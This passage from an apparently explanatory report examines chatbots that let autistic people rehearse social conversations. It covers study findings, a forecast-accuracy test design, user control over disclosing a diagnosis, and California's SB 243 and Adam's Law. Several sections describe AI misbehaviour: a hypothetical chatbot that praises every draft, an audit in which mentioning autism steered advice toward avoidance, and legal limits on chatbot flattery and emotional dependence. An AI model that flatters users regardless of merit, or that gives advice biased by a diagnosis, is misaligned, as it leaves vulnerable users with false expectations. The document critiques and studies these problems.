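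Participants liked Suggest less (5.13 for wanting to keep using it). It did well with "Just as long as we don't go to a seafood restaurant", which it changed to "Just a heads up, I'm not really a seafood fan!" But when one participant questioned whether they needed to invite other people to the party, Suggest produced a neutral question about whether to keep the party small. She pointed out that this removed her preference, and that she would be unhappier if she never expressed one. Participants also tended to disagree that the suggestions sounded like their own writing (3 out of 7).

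Preview sometimes warned people about an impression they wanted to make. It warned one participant that a message might seem dismissive of large groups, and she replied that this was exactly her point. Participants disagreed about when the warnings should appear. One compared automatic checks to a sword hanging over his head, while another thought a button for requesting checks would encourage users to overthink.

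These eight people found the previews useful, but the study does not show that the previews were accurate or that anyone learned from them. Ben was imaginary, so there was no real reaction to compare with Preview's predictions. A stronger test would have users exchange messages with real people, ask those people how each message came across, and compare their answers with the predictions. It should also check whether users become better at predicting reactions without the app.

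### Three answers to one invitation

Suppose the woman who wants to have lunch with her coworker tries out "Do you want to get lunch on Thursday at noon?" A chatbot could respond in three different ways.

A chatbot that approves of everything might tell a woman who has drafted an invitation, "That's perfect! She'll love it." The invitation is good, and the praise might give her the courage to ask. But she would have heard the same about a bad invitation, so she learns nothing about her wording. She also comes to expect a yes and has no plan for any other answer.

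When an autistic woman practices inviting a coworker to lunch, a chatbot that corrects her to fit a social norm might say, "That's too abrupt. Smile, ask about her weekend, and then mention lunch casually." This gives her a routine that could help with a coworker who likes small talk. It also teaches her that her own way of asking is wrong, without explaining who would mind it or why. If the coworker then declines, she may conclude that she did not smile enough.

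A calibrated reply would describe several plausible reactions and the reasons for them:

> "Your question is clear, and naming a day makes it easy to answer. She might say yes, or be busy and suggest another day. She might also say 'Maybe some time', which could mean she is busy or would rather not. If she says that, you could tell her she's welcome to suggest a day, and then wait for her to bring it up. If you have hardly spoken, the invitation may surprise her. You could mention your shared project first, but you don't have to."

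This reply teaches her that the same invitation can get different answers, and that a refusal doesn't necessarily mean she asked badly. It also gives her a way to respond to a vague answer without pressing the coworker, and leaves the small talk up to her. But it is much longer than the other replies, and someone who is already anxious may not want to consider four possible reactions. She might prefer to start with the most likely one and ask for others later.

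The calibrated reply is an illustration, and no trial has compared these three approaches. The reply's quality is also limited by how accurately the chatbot can predict coworkers' reactions.

### A test for false expectations

Researchers could measure whether practice makes people's expectations more accurate. Before practising, participants would list real invitations or requests they planned to make over the next few weeks and estimate the chance that each person would accept. They would estimate again after practising and then record what happened. Researchers would randomly assign participants to practise with an always-approving partner, practise with a more realistic one or not practise at all.

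The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. It counts an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0, and takes the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A lower score is better. If a share *p* of people accept and someone always forecasts *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The table applies the formula to forecasts from the earlier worked example, assuming that 60 percent of people accept and counting a warm reaction as an acceptance.

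| Learner | Constant forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Too optimistic after affirming practice | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Accurate | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Too pessimistic before practice | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| The same pessimist after affirming practice | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Suppose a person who underestimates how warmly others will respond to her gives each of a chatbot's 40 warm replies a tenth of the weight of a real person's. The false approval raises her forecasts and makes them more accurate, but it could make an overconfident person's forecasts worse. A trial that mixed the two groups could therefore find no average effect even if practice affected both. Researchers should also report whether each person's forecasts were too high or too low, which the Brier score does not show.

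Even the accurate learner scores 0.24, because she cannot tell who will accept. She could do better by learning which openings work. If one opening succeeds 80 percent of the time and another 30 percent, someone who uses them equally often and knows both rates would score 0.185, while someone who knows only the 55 percent average would score about 0.25.

If practice raised all participants' forecasts from 0.60 to 0.95, the test would need about 60 independent outcomes for an 80 percent chance of detecting the worse scores. If forecasts rose only to 0.70, it would need about 750. Practice might also improve the invitations, so that more people accept them, or encourage participants to approach people who are less likely to say yes. Listing the planned conversations in advance and including a group that does not practise would help separate these effects.

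### Whose idea of a typical reaction?

A chatbot meant to be realistic can still mislead users. Its simulated coworkers' reactions are based on its training, and may suit a different country or kind of workplace from the user's. People also differ in how they react to the same remark. The non-autistic people who tried NeuroBridge, for example, disagreed about which remarks were blunt. A program that presents one reaction as typical hides this disagreement, and an autistic user may have fewer people to ask whether that reaction is typical.

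Human checks can catch some of these errors. The Noora team reviewed every opening statement before users saw it. For CARE, experienced counsellors based the simulated patients on cases they knew and set rules for how the patients should behave. Louie and colleagues then used only the patients that other counsellors had rated highly. At least 88 of the 94 participants found each patient authentic. But those patients failed to react to empathy, so users can learn the wrong lesson from a character they find convincing.

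Reviewers should check whether each of the chatbot's replies sounds natural and how its reactions change when the learner says something different. Reviewers should include both autistic and non-autistic people, because they may disagree about what is rude. They can't check every possible reply in an open-ended conversation, so developers would have to either narrow the program or accept less thorough checking.

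A chatbot can also indicate when it is unsure. One TwIPS participant asked for the program to display its confidence, to remind users that it could be wrong and that they should trust their own instincts too. The display would help only if the confidence were justified, which developers could check by applying the Brier score to the chatbot's own predictions about real recipients.

### The user's goals, style and diagnosis

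A chatbot needs information about a user's goals before it can judge their performance, because making a friend, keeping a job and becoming less afraid of the telephone call for different feedback. It could ask about goals at the start and let users exclude any they reject, such as making more eye contact. It could then check whether a message is clear without judging whether it sounds non-autistic. Participants in the TwIPS study wanted suggestions that matched their own way of writing, and one proposed giving advice on a draft instead of replacing it. Users would then have to write the new version themselves, which is also better practice.

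No trial has compared a coach that respects the user's style with one that does not. Such a trial should measure masking and fatigue as well as conversation skills. Users should still be able to choose to learn non-autistic manners.

Users also need control over what a chatbot does with a diagnosis. In their audit, Wohn and colleagues found that mentioning autism often shifted advice towards staying home or avoiding something new. They also describe earlier research in which a model replied "I'm sorry to hear that" to a user who mentioned being an autistic dad. Some autistic people disclose their diagnosis to get more relevant advice, while others keep it to themselves because they fear stigma or a data leak.

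A single "autistic user" setting would not suit every autistic person. A chatbot could instead ask users what to change, such as using literal language or taking noise into account, without assuming that they want fewer invitations. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, users should be able to see whether it has stored their diagnosis and stop the diagnosis from influencing new advice. These controls address a problem the audit measured, but nobody has tested whether they would solve it.

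### Moving from the chatbot to people

A coach could end each exercise by helping the user plan a conversation with a person, and later ask how it went. PEERS assigns homework of this kind. In the avatar trial, participants served real customers remotely, an intermediate step between simulation and a face-to-face meeting.

The avatar trial cannot show how much the real encounters contributed, partly because the control group had some too. To measure progress, Kumazaki and colleagues sent both groups to community cafés five times, for about an hour each time. About 10 people visited each hour, so even the participants who never used an avatar had several hours of practice with strangers. In planned practice, the other person may also be unkind, which a chatbot cannot control. Users should make their first attempts with somebody they have reason to trust.

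Planning for real conversations would also make it easier to notice when a chatbot is replacing them. The chatbot could ask whether the user had sent last week's invitation before offering another rehearsal. That seems more useful than tracking time spent chatting, since a user could spend the same hour preparing for a job interview or avoiding people. No trial has tested whether a time limit leads autistic users to see more people, and a strict limit could cut somebody off during a crisis.

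### What the law requires

*Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), California's first law regulating companion chatbots, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

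SB 243 also set rules for users whom the operator knew to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. A second law, Adam's Law, will replace those rules with much stricter ones. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law. Most of its requirements begin in July 2027.

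For users under 18, Adam's Law, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Operators must also try to stop chatbots from claiming a special understanding of the child or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. By default, a child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot cannot use earlier conversations in new ones. Only a parent can change these settings.

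Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that proposed state regulations would not accept a user's own statement of age. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires operators to estimate users' ages.

The rules could affect conversation practice in ways legislators may not have intended. Unless a parent changes the setting, a coach cannot use earlier conversations, so it cannot easily build on a child's past mistakes. The law also requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest in a child. This is an important protection, but it appears to rule out a rehearsal in which a 17-year-old asks a simulated classmate on a date and the classmate accepts. Operators must also prevent a chatbot from trying to treat a child's behavioural health unless it is a regulated medical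 device, which could discourage companies from offering a coach as autism therapy.

The laws apply based on what a chatbot can do, not how a company advertises it. Eichen and Leong expect the laws to cover some general assistants. A companion app like Paradot fits the definition well. Noora probably does not, because it offers short exercises rather than a relationship.

For adults, the laws leave out most of the safeguards discussed here. SB 243 does not limit flattery or require anyone to check whether a chatbot's social advice is accurate. A company could comply with it while selling autistic adults a practice chatbot that agrees with everything they say. Extending the children's rules to autistic adults would be a poor solution because it would treat them as less able to decide for themselves. Requiring companies to publish how often their chatbots endorse harmful or inconsiderate actions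 would help all users without singling anyone out.

SB 243 also does not require companies to give notice before closing a service, and the official summary of Adam's Law does not mention such a requirement. Longer notice than Moxie's owners received would give users time to find another way to practise, and a copy of their goals and saved scenarios would make the change easier. Companies could prepare for this while they still have money, for example by setting aside enough to run the service for a few months after deciding to close it.
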